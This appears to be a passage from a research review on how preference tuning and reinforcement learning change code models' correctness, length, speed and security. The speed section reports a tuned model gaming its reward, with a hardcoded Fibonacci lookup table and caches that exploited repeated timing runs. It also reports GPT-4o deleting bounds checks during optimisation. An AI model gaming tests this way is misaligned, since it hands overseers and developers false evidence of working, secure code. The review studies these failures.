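Even before tuning, a code model has a preference of sorts, because it gives some programs a higher probability than others. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues measured these probabilities for six base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and StarCoder2, using 2,516 pairs of vulnerable code and its fix from real commits. They report that the models are biased toward insecure code in about 92% of cases.

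That figure needs unpacking. The researchers compared each pair on three measures and counted it as misaligned if the vulnerable version won on any of them. One measure is the total log-probability of the code, $\sum_t \log P(y_t)$. Another is perplexity, which averages over the $N$ tokens before exponentiating:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(y_t)\Big)$$

Lower perplexity means that the model gives the code a higher average log-probability per token. The fix had the higher total log-probability in only 15% to 16% of pairs, but the lower perplexity in 73% to 76%. Both measures use the same token probabilities and differ only in that perplexity adjusts for length. The third measure is the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

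Length is the obvious possible explanation, because the fixes were longer and every extra token lowers the total log-probability. On average, they were 71 to 136 tokens longer, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. At a perplexity of 5, for example, each token lowers the total by about 1.6 units, so 75 extra tokens lower it by about 120, however natural the fix looks.

Melo and colleagues reject this explanation because they found almost no correlation between the number of extra tokens and whether the model favoured the fix ($r=-0.078$ for CodeLlama-7B). But the correlation would also be weak if nearly any added check lowered the fix's total below that of the vulnerable code, since further tokens would then not change the outcome. Pairs matched for length would be a better test, and their opening example is such a pair. In a fix to NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing,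 the developers moved a bounds check ahead of the code it protects, which added almost no tokens. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B still gave the vulnerable order a slightly higher total (−300 against −305) and a slightly lower perplexity (4.98 against 5.11). So the bias can exist without a difference in length, but one example doesn't show how common that is.

The researchers keep the total as their main measure because they argue that it determines which version the model will write, but this does not quite hold for a model that always takes the most probable next token. Such a model chooses at the point where the two versions diverge, so the length of what follows does not affect the choice. The study therefore does not establish that base models will write the vulnerable version 85% of the time, and its perplexity results suggest that they often predict the secure version well.

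If a dataset builder samples preference pairs from such a model and the model seldom writes the fix, few pairs will contain one, and even a judge that spots every vulnerability could not choose the fix in the rest. DPO does not directly put longer programs at the same disadvantage, because it uses only changes in probability relative to the reference model.

### How a taste for length becomes bloat

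Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good programs and chooses the one with 50 extra tokens 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the longer program higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy raises the longer program's odds by a factor of 58, the same as DPO would with a 60% majority. But a reward model also scores programs that no judge has seen. If it adds the same bonus for each extra token, a program with 200 extra tokens scores 1.62 higher, and its odds should rise by a factor of 11 million. Real training stops well before this, but the reward still increases with every added token.

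Early preference tuning of chat models also favoured longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning with reward models in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised fine-tuned model. Of the possible causes they tested, the main one was the reward models, which picked up length biases in the preference data too easily.

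DPO does away with the reward model but not with the problem. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO exploited length on two standard datasets of human feedback and across a range of training settings. Its remedy is to charge a price $\alpha$ for each token. If the score of an answer is reduced by $\alpha$ times its length $|y|$, the derivation of the DPO loss goes through as before and leaves one extra term:

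$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(x,y_w)-\log\rho(x,y_l)\big]+\alpha\big[|y_w|-|y_l|\big]\Big)$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the new term is positive and already accounts for part of the label, so the model has less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha=0.01$, the initial gradient is about a quarter smaller than in ordinary DPO if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, and about a quarter larger if it is 50 tokens shorter. In tests on text, the new term kept answers from growing much longer without hurting their quality as judged by GPT-4, and it raised length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20%.

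Later work traced part of the effect to the loss. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so the same shift per token changes the total more in a long answer. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 raises the total by 10 for a 200-token answer and by 5 for a 100-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the weight of the extra length and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

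Repeated rounds of tuning can make answers progressively longer, because when long answers win one round, the model writes longer candidates for the next. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scored new answers by how much DPO tuning had changed the model's probability of producing them, then used those scores to label new preference pairs. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter.

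The chat literature has had several remedies for length bias since 2024, and evaluations have changed too. AlpacaEval 2, for example, corrects its win rates for length. But judges may still favour long answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers labelled the same set of answers in two ways, once with GPT-4o as a judge and once by preferring the answer from the larger model. After DPO, the model tuned on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model tuned on the size-based labels. The researchers think this is probably due to GPT-4o's known bias towards longer answers.

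These remedies were not designed for a problem that arises in code, where a length penalty applies to every token, including those of an input check. In the upload example, the penalty would favour Program A, which has the path traversal flaw. A developer who corrects for bloat this way adds a preference for short code, which can have its own side effects.

### Length bias without a judge

Reinforcement learning can change the length of answers even if nobody compares them, through a detail in how the algorithm averages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for training on rewards that a program can compute, such as passing tests. It samples $G$ answers to the same task and gives each an advantage $\hat A_i$, which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each step, the algorithm then maximises

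$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\frac{u_{i,1}+u_{i,2}+\dots+u_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ relative to what it was when the model wrote the answer. The trouble, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed, lies in the division by $n_i$. Take two failed answers of 100 and 400 tokens, both with an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer has a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one has a weight of −0.0025. Training pushes the short failure down four times as hard per token, so the model drifts toward longer failures. The same bias turned up in many open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

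For successful answers the sign is reversed, and training raises the probability of each token more in short answers than in long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes both effects and finds that training on incorrect answers contributes substantially to the growth in length. A model that passes most of its tests should therefore drift toward shorter answers, and one that fails most of them toward longer ones, so the bias does not favour longer code in general.

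The effect also seems modest in ordinary GRPO. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens over the first 100 training steps, while its correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because successes and failures roughly balance within a step, but is much stronger in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole answers.

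The usual correction is to stop dividing by the length of each answer. DAPO, a later algorithm, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token counts the same. Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides by a constant. *$\lambda$-GRPO* (2025) considers both corrections partial and proposes letting the model learn how to weight its tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) presents the original and DAPO formulas and finds that, with the original averaging, a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, though some of that gap may reflect harder problems.

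All of these figures count tokens in the whole answer. For a model that reasons before it writes code, most of the answer may be reasoning. In *ReCode* (2025), a model learned by reinforcement learning to use updated programming libraries. The length of its chain of reasoning rose from around 300 to around 400, but the final program could have stayed the same length or become shorter.

### From longer answers to longer programs

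For now, the link from longer answers to longer programs is an inference. Kadam knows of no measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code, and neither the GRPO mechanism nor the reward-model one has been tested on code quality. Coding agents do write verbose code, but no one has traced this to preference tuning. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise describes the biases of model judges as less well documented for code than for other material.

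*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) comes closest to a direct test, though its experiment covers judges alone. Moon, Hwang and colleagues asked six language models whether solutions to programming problems were correct, then changed the programs without altering what they did and asked again. One change inserted a function that the program never calls, which made the average Python program about 64% longer.

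Adding one useless function to a program did not have a consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs in each of C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 2 to 5 points more of them, and in Python it also accepted more incorrect programs. More padding could lead judges to call wrong code correct. Longer variable names had a more consistent effect. When Moon and colleagues replaced the names with strings of 24 random letters, the share of wrong Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fell from 80.7% to 69.0%. Even slightly longer names made judges more likely to call code correct, and the effect grew with the length of the name.

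The judges seem to have favoured this code because it looked complex, not because it was thorough, since random names make a program worse. Comments can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues left the comments in, the CodeFavor judge built on Mistral-7B dropped from 59.5% to 53.3% on correctness. Judges can learn to resist such tricks to some extent. When Paul and colleagues used pairs that had been altered to fool a judge, Themis-RM-32B picked the correct program in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 62% to 65% for AceCodeRM-32B. None of these experiments used the judge's verdicts to tune a code model, so they show that training could exploit this weakness, but not that it does.

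Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found a similar pattern for prose. In chat, model judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers favoured shorter ones. The study compared 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with developers' votes on code completions, edits and chat answers. The researchers scored every pair of responses on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then fitted separate models to the developers' votes and to each judge's to estimate how much weight each quality received. Tuning on these judges' labels would presumably make a coding assistant's explanations longer, whether or not its code also grew.

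One of Mittal and colleagues' examples does concern the program itself. Given two edits, the developer picked the one with less error handling and more comments, and the model judges picked the other. If that pattern were common, model judges would push toward code made longer by extra checks and exception handlers. Such code would resemble the over-engineered programs that repeated security fixes produced in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. But this is a single case, and Mittal and colleagues did not use program length itself to explain the votes.

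Most of the data needed to test whether people favour longer code already exists. The *Copilot Arena* (2025) extension shows a developer two completions from different models and records which one the developer accepts. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets people run both programs before they vote. Two experts rejudged 470 of its sessions and agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time. Where they disagreed, both programs often ran but differed in how they handled inputs, error messages or interaction with the user. A proper test would relate these choices to program length, excluding comments and comparing only working programs.

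The little evidence available suggests that the length of code developers accept depends on the task. In *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024), participants accepted longer snippets when they were building a management system. However, the assistants' suggestions averaged only one to two lines, which leaves little room for bloat.

The risk of favouring longer code also depends on where the labels come from. Tests don't score length, so a dataset labelled by tests can favour long programs only if they pass more often. The risk is higher for datasets such as *CodeUltraFeedback*, in which a language model scores the answers. A bias towards length could also improve security by accident. In the commits that Melo and colleagues collected, the fix was longer on average than the vulnerable version, so a judge that favoured longer code would often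 choose it. The tuned model would then learn to write more code, but only some of it would be checks that stop an attack.

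## What does tuning for speed do to correctness and security?

A computer can measure which of two programs runs faster, so training signals for speed aren't affected by what developers or model judges overlook, but they rely on tests to check that the faster program still works. Early attempts to train models for speed produced many broken programs. Later methods that reward both correctness and speed improved on the untuned model in both, although a wrong program can still earn the speed reward if the tests are too weak to catch the error. Almost no research has examined how tuning for speed affects security.

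### Faster programs that no longer worked

Early work trained models on edits by human programmers. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) collected 77,967 pairs of C++ programs. Each pair contains a programmer's solution to a competition problem and a later solution by the same programmer that ran more than 10% faster. They fine-tuned models on this dataset, PIE, to turn the slower program into the faster one. This is SFT rather than preference tuning, because the slower program appears only in the prompt. They measured speed with a processor simulator, because an ordinary timing tool had shown an average speed-up of 1.12 times across 500 pairs of identical programs.

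These are some of their results when a model gets one attempt at each program. An edit that fails a test or slows the program down counts as a speed-up of 1.

| Model | Average speed-up | Correct edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 1.20× | 80.7% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on about 4,000 selected pairs | 2.70× | 59.1% |
| CodeLlama 13B, two examples in the prompt | 1.02× | 40.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned on all pairs | 1.52× | 55.4% |
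| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned on about 4,000 selected pairs | 1.43× | 70.6% |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned on all pairs with speed labels | 2.95× | 38.6% |

GPT-3.5's code became much faster, but its correctness fell by more than 20 points. CodeLlama was so poor at the task that ordinary fine-tuning improved both speed and correctness. Its correctness fell when the researchers labelled each training program from 1 to 10 by how close it came to the fastest known solution, then asked the model for a 10. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) states that this kind of training reduces correctness by up to about 30%. PIE does not give that number, but the fall from 55.4% to 38.6% is a relative drop of about 30%.

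Shypula and colleagues suspect that asking for top speed leaves the model with fewer programs to choose from. When they gave the 7B model six attempts, all at level 10, it produced a correct program for 60.0% of the test cases. Two attempts each at levels 10, 9 and 8 raised this to 64.4%. The loss of correctness also depends on the training data. CodeLlama made far fewer mistakes when trained only on the pairs with the largest speed-ups, with at most four from any one problem, than when trained on all the pairs.

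A broken edit does little harm when the developer already has a working program, because they can keep the original. When a model writes a new program, there is no original to fall back on. Most of the broken edits were also easy to catch. Among the failures of the best GPT-3.5 model, 12.5% did not compile and 27.6% failed nearly every test, while only 6.9% failed a quarter of the tests or fewer. These figures leave out mistakes that no test triggered.

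*ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether any existing method could make Python programs faster without this loss, and concluded that none could. Most of the methods it tested were prompts. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its own edits, the average speed-up rose from 1.64 to 2.72, but pass@1 fell from 66.6% to 47.8%. Revising in response to test results gave a speed-up of 2.19 and a pass@1 of 60.8%.

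They also fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B in three ways. Training on pairs of slow and fast programs made programs 1.11 times as fast, with 43.0% of edits correct. Adding test results to the prompt raised these figures to 1.41 and 45.0%. Adding a programmer's earlier versions of the program raised correctness to 70.2%, but the speed-up was only 1.01. The starting programs had already passed their tests, so a model that returned them unchanged would have scored higher on correctness.

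ECCO's conclusion is somewhat broader than its evidence. When CodeLlama 7B wrote programs from a description instead of editing them, fine-tuning made the programs faster relative to human solutions (from the 37th to the 47th percentile), and pass@1 stayed at 8.3%. But the test set had only 48 problems, so 8.3% is four problems. ECCO also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and in PIE's experiments LoRA gave CodeLlama almost no speed-up on a single attempt. ECCO therefore provides little evidence about what full training on preferences can do.

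### Training on both properties

Gee and colleagues applied DPO to four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model first wrote 100 solutions to each of 384 simple Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. The researchers ran every solution 50 times, repeated the measurement if the timings varied too much, and averaged five such measurements. For each model, they kept only the problems with at least two passing solutions and one failing one, which left 183 problems for the smallest model and 261 for the largest. They then built three training sets: passing against failing programs, fast against slow programs, and both kinds of pair. For every pass through the data, they drew a new pair for each problem to keep the model from memorising a few solutions.

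Training on any of the three sets of pairs raised pass@k above the untuned model's, both on MBPP and on HumanEval, which supplied no training problems. The best models' programs took up to 6% less time to run on MBPP and up to 3% less on HumanEval. Gee and colleagues believe theirs was the first work to improve both correctness and speed in code generation. They add that training on all the pairs was not optimal for either. Passing-against-failing pairs worked best for correctness but tended to yield somewhat slower programs, while quick-against-slow pairs worked best for speed.

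The speed gain is small and was measured by run time. Kadam later found that in about half the cases, efficiency techniques reduced run time without reducing the number of instructions. Gee and colleagues also compared run times only on problems that every version of a model could solve (30% of HumanEval for the smallest model), so harder problems, where a fast algorithm matters most, are underrepresented.

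Code length changed much more, although nobody had rewarded short code. The median solution became up to 48% shorter on MBPP and up to 23% shorter on HumanEval. Slow solutions in the training data tended to be longer, so a preference for quick programs was partly a preference for short ones. Much of what disappeared was harmless, such as comments, test code and calls to the finished function. If a stray function call sometimes made a good solution fail, removing such calls might also explain why training on pairs of two passing programs improved correctness. It is unknown whether input checks disappeared as well. SFT on the same solutions made programs longer and generally slower, even when the researchers used only the fastest quarter.

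Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, used reinforcement learning with PPO. Their reward depends on whether a program passes its tests and how its run time compares with a human-written solution's. It penalises wrong or slow programs and is highest for correct, fast ones. They argue that a reward has to cover both properties, or the model may pursue one at the expense of the other. In four models, pass@1 rose by between 1.84% and 14.51%, and 65% to 72% of programs ran faster than the original model's.

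These two studies weaken the idea that tuning for speed always reduces correctness, but their main comparison is with an untuned model. Training on correctness alone might have raised pass@1 further, in which case adding the speed signal lowered it, and a comparison with the untuned model would not show the loss.

### What speed costs compared with training for correctness

In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), Feng, Yang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team compared several ways of tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. For DPO, they varied the mix of speed pairs (a faster and a slower correct program) and correctness pairs (a correct and an incorrect program). They tested the tuned models on EvalPerf, which has 109 tasks, and Mercury, which has 256 harder ones. Both benchmarks score a program's speed relative to other solutions to the same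 task, and higher scores are better.

| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf pass@1 | Mercury speed | Mercury pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.60 | 77.50 | 74.80 | 77.20 |
| SFT on the fastest correct programs | 77.85 | 79.19 | 66.36 | 83.20 |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 84.60 | 87.20 | 71.45 | 87.11 |
| DPO, half speed pairs | 87.61 | 81.89 | 72.23 | 85.47 |
| DPO, speed pairs only | 84.80 | 74.70 | 72.21 | 77.30 |
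| RLOO | 81.97 | 82.46 | 76.00 | 89.92 |
| GRPO | 83.96 | 81.39 | 79.15 | 87.50 |
| DPO with 10% speed pairs, then RLOO | 88.82 | 84.32 | 79.04 | 90.78 |

On EvalPerf, the model trained on an even mixture of correctness and speed pairs beats the untuned model by 10 points on speed and 4 on correctness. But training on correctness pairs alone gave a higher pass@1, 87.20%. Replacing half of those pairs with speed pairs raised speed by 3 points and lowered correctness by 5. On Mercury, it raised speed by less than 1 point and lowered correctness by 1.6.

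Training on speed pairs alone gave even worse results. On EvalPerf, the model's code was no faster than after training on correctness pairs, and its pass@1 fell below that of the untuned model. On Mercury, pass@1 did not change. The researchers also varied the share of speed pairs in steps of 10%. Averaged over the two benchmarks, speed rose and correctness fell as the share grew to 90%, then both dropped at 100%. In Code-Optimise, by contrast, training on quick-against-slow pairs alone improved correctness, perhaps because its models' initial output was untidy and easy to correct.

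SFT trained the model to imitate the fastest correct programs that the researchers could sample, but its speed on Mercury, the harder benchmark, fell by 8 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's few correct solutions to hard problems were mostly brute force, so even the fastest were slow. Yin and colleagues described this danger of SFT.

### How a speed bonus can favour a wrong program

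For reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues designed a gated reward, which gives a bonus for speed only to programs that pass their tests. It counts CPU instructions and compares each program with the others that the model wrote for the same task, since nobody can be sure that a hand-written reference is as fast as possible. Let $N$ be the number of instructions that a passing program needs, and $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$ the highest and lowest numbers among the passing programs. The reward simplifies to:

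$$R=1+\frac{\log(N_{\max}/N)}{\max\big(1,\ \log(N_{\max}/N_{\min})\big)}$$

The slowest passing program gets 1, and the fastest gets up to 2. The logarithm prevents a few extremely slow programs from dominating. A program that fails any test gets 0, one without the required function gets −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.5.

Real tests miss some mistakes, so tuning for speed can reward code that is fast but wrong. In an invented example, the task is to decide whether a list contains two numbers, at different positions, that add up to a target.

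```python
# Program C
def has_pair(nums, target):
    for i, a in enumerate(nums):
        for b in nums[i + 1:]:
            if a + b == target:
                return True
    return False

# Program D
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set(nums)
    return any(target - a in seen for a in nums)
```

Program C is correct but compares every pair. Program D looks up each number's partner in a set, which is much faster on long lists, but it can pair a number with itself. For the list 1, 3, 7 and the target 6, it returns "yes" because 3 + 3 = 6. If the tests use only the list 1, 4, 7 with the targets 11 and 6, both programs pass.

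If the reward depends only on passing the tests, Programs C and D both get 1, so training doesn't favor the faulty Program D. A speed bonus does favor it, but only slightly on three numbers, where the difference in instructions is small. If the researchers instead measure speed on 10,000 different odd numbers with an odd target, Program C makes about 50 million comparisons and Program D about 10,000 lookups, so Program C's reward is 1 and Program D's is 2. The long list doesn't expose the mistake either, because no whole number is half of an odd target. Adding a test with the list 1, 3, 7 and the target 6 would cut Program D's reward to 0.

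A correct program can be about as fast as Program D if it adds each number to the set only after looking for its partner. So speed and correctness do not conflict in this task, but the reward does not distinguish between the two fast programs. Waghjale and colleagues call a change like the one in Program D a spurious optimisation.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of using inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones. For the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, these inputs raised the speed score from 81.94 to 90.81 on EvalPerf and from 76.90 to 80.59 on Mercury. Pass@1 fell from 80.85% to 78.06% on EvalPerf and from 90.70% to 88.75% on Mercury. The researchers say the risk to correctness is greatest where tests cover too little. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper lists the same four scores without these inputs for both the base model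 and the instruction-tuned one, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The model also exploited the reward in two ways. When asked for Fibonacci numbers, it wrote a program that looked up the answers in a table ending at the 30th. Such programs passed the existing tests but failed on new inputs. In other programs, it added a cache of earlier results. The evaluation script ran each program several times on the same input, so every run after the first took almost no time. The cached programs could be correct, but their measured speed was an artefact of the test procedure.

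### Why GRPO lost correctness late in training

Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that scores each program against the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO made programs faster more quickly, but after 5 to 10 of the 30 training episodes its pass@1 began to fall noticeably. RLOO kept its correctness better. The difference lies in how they calculate a program's advantage:

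$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\text{mean of the other rewards}$$

GRPO can give a 2% saving in instructions as much weight as being the only program that works. For example, if only one program in a group of four passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four pass and one needs 2% fewer instructions, the rewards are 1.02, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the best program an advantage of 1.73 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. With RLOO, the advantages are 1 and 0.02. GRPO's division also enlarges any error in the speed measurement by the same factor as the saving.

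This could also explain the timing of the fall. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of passing programs, so differences in speed make up more of GRPO's training signal. Feng and colleagues found that GRPO kept its correctness about as well as RLOO when they rounded the rewards to erase tiny differences, which supports the general explanation. Even without rounding, the GRPO model in the table passes more tests than the untuned model.

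The starting model mattered too. These are the scores after reinforcement learning from four different starting points:

| Starting model | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf pass@1 | Mercury speed | Mercury pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.81 | 78.06 | 80.59 | 88.75 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 83.96 | 81.39 | 79.15 | 87.50 |
| After DPO with 10% speed pairs | 87.35 | 84.32 | 80.52 | 88.83 |
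| After DPO with 50% speed pairs | 88.27 | 83.42 | 78.66 | 86.48 |

Starting from the base model gave the fastest programs but the lowest pass@1 on EvalPerf. Feng and colleagues attribute the speed to the base model writing a greater variety of programs. DPO with 10% speed pairs improved on the instruction-tuned starting model on all four measures. They think that if a model is already accurate, more of its later training can go toward speed. They therefore chose this DPO model as the starting point for RLOO, which produced the best overall balance of speed and correctness.

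Even this method may sacrifice some correctness. Its pass@1 on EvalPerf is 84.32%, which is 3 points below that of DPO on correctness pairs alone, a gap of about three of the benchmark's 109 tasks. On Mercury, its pass@1 is nearly 4 points higher than that of DPO on correctness pairs alone.

### Does faster code have more vulnerabilities?

Security checks take time to run, so in the upload example Program A would get a higher gated reward unless the tests included a hostile file name. A search found no studies that tuned a code model for speed and then tested its programs for vulnerabilities.

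PIE did not look for vulnerabilities, but it examined 120 edits by its fastest model and found that 10 of them gained speed by allocating smaller arrays. It treats these speed-ups as possibly spurious, because the tests may not have included inputs that needed the full array. In C++, a program that writes past the end of an array can overwrite other data in memory, a flaw that attackers often exploit (CWE-787). The 10 edits show that speed-tuned models sometimes make the kind of change that can create this flaw, though some of the smaller arrays may have been large enough for any input the problem allowed.

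The caching trick in the Qwen study could also be risky outside a benchmark. The example that Feng and colleagues print has no limit on cache size, so an attacker could send new inputs to a public server until the stored results filled its memory.

More direct evidence comes from prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten C and Java programs that analysers and experts had found secure and asked GPT-4o to revise each one ten times in a row. They repeated this with four kinds of instruction and checked for new vulnerabilities after every round, using static analysers and manual review.

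| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Of which critical | Share concerning memory safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve performance | 124 | 37 | 42.7% |
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 12.6% |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | 15.8% |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 | 19.4% |

Revising code without a specific goal also introduced flaws, so the last row is the fairest comparison. Asking for better performance led to nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as revising without a specific goal, and to the most critical ones of any instruction. In one case, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory allocation function in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory pool, with several places where the program used memory it had already released.

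This case suggests that optimisation can harm security by deleting checks or by replacing simple code with faster, more intricate code. Across all four instructions, programs that had grown more complex tended to have more vulnerabilities ($r=0.64$). A preference for speed could therefore weaken security even if the tuned model kept every check.

As Shukla and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment exaggerates the danger for ordinary use because no developer reviewed the code between rounds. It also doesn't show that training would have the same effect. A prompt can only draw on associations the model already has, such as the one between fast C code and missing bounds checks. Training would strengthen that association if programs without checks ran faster and still passed their tests.

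The effect on security would probably depend on the programming language. PIE used C++, where missing bounds checks are dangerous, but the DPO and reinforcement learning experiments in Code-Optimise and the Qwen study used Python, which checks list bounds automatically. In Python, tuning for speed is more likely to remove checks on file paths, permissions and user input. Competition problems seldom need these checks because the problem statement guarantees the form of the input, so the fastest solution can skip them. A model trained on such problems might then skip them in a web application too.

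## What does tuning for short, simple or smell-free code do to its other properties?

Developers who ask for clean code usually want it short, simple and free of obvious design problems. These properties are easy to label because a computer can count tokens, branches and linter warnings. In the fullest test, Yin and colleagues tuned models separately for each of the six properties described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning made the programs cleaner, simpler or shorter in every model. The published scores also show some of the effects on correctness. Tuning for simplicity did not reduce correctness, but tuning for brevity produced fewer working programs than training for correctness did in at least half the models. The study did not measure the effect of either on security.

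### How the experiment worked

The problems came from APPS, a benchmark built from programming contest and practice sites. Yin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for testing. For another 4,500, they combined the human solutions with ten programs per problem from each of three larger models. They discarded every program that failed a test, which left 120,833, or about 27 per problem.

The conciseness pairs set the shortest program against the longest, and the contrast is extreme, with chosen programs averaging 114 tokens and rejected ones 756. When Yin and colleagues instead used the 10th and 90th percentiles for conciseness, complexity and efficiency, results dropped by about 3% on average. The smell pairs are less controlled. For each kind of smell that Pylint found, the researchers paired an affected program with a randomly chosen clean one, so the two could also differ in other ways.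 Longer programs have more lines where Pylint can find a smell, so the clean programs were probably shorter on average, in which case tuning on the smell pairs also favored short code.

The researchers trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on each set of pairs in four ways: SFT, DPO, SFT followed by DPO, and their own method, adaptive preference optimisation (APO). APO mixes the two losses, with a weight $w$ that changes during training:

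$$\ell_{\mathrm{APO}}=w\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-w)\,\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}},\qquad w=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the $n$ tokens of the chosen program, which equals one divided by the perplexity. At a perplexity of 5, $w$ is 0.2 and SFT has 80% of the weight. When $w$ reaches 0.9, DPO has 90%. DPO can reach zero loss while the chosen program becomes less probable, as the three-response example showed, but under APO a fall in that probability lowers $w$ and shifts weight back to SFT. When Yin and colleagues tracked the probabilities on their correctness and efficiency data, APO raised those of the chosen programs and quickly lowered those of the rejected ones.

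### Where tuning worked and where it failed

Each tuned model wrote five programs for each of the 500 test problems. For two of the models, the table gives the share of passing programs that had the target property. "Simpler" and "shorter" are relative to a solution that APPS provides for the same problem.

| Target | Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
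| Smell-free | Magicoder 6.7B | 85.7% | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.4% | 97.5% |
| Smell-free | Qwen 7B | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Simpler | Magicoder 6.7B | 45.7% | 96.9% | 68.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Simpler | Qwen 7B | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Shorter | Magicoder 6.7B | 65.7% | 93.4% | 61.1% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Shorter | Qwen 7B | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

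SFT raised all three rates in all six models. DPO alone had much smaller effects, and it made Magicoder's programs smellier and longer, the opposite of its aim. After DPO for conciseness, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's share of short programs also fell slightly, from 66.7% to 64.6%. Falls of this size could be due to chance. The untuned Magicoder solved 80 of the 500 problems, so its original rates are based on at most 400 programs, and the results come from a single set of outputs.

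DPO's general weakness is harder to attribute to chance, because it did far worse than SFT on all three targets in every model. The squeezing effect would explain it, because people and larger models wrote the pairs, and the model in training was probably already unlikely to write the rejected programs.

Yin and colleagues predicted that SFT would be enough for smells, as for correctness, and that adding DPO after SFT would help with complexity and conciseness, as with efficiency. Their predictions for smells and conciseness matched the results. Adding DPO lowered the smell-free rate in five of the six models and raised the conciseness rate in all six. Their prediction for complexity was mostly wrong, since in five of the six models SFT alone produced simple, working solutions to more problems than SFT followed by DPO.

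APO was meant to avoid trade-offs between code properties. It raised the smell-free rate above that of SFT in five of the six models, but all six produced code that was both correct and smell-free for fewer problems than with SFT (17.0% against 20.4% for Magicoder). APO therefore seems to have traded correctness for fewer smells, at least compared with SFT.

### What the scores reveal about correctness

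Yin and colleagues report pass@5 only for the models tuned for correctness. For the others, they report Clean@5, Simple@5 or Concise@5, which count only passing programs with the target property. These scores cannot exceed pass@5, so each one gives a minimum for it:

| Model | Untuned pass@5 | Clean@5 after SFT for smells | Simple@5 after SFT for complexity | Concise@5 after SFT for conciseness |
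|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 8.6% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 9.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 20.4% | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 17.8% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 15.8% |
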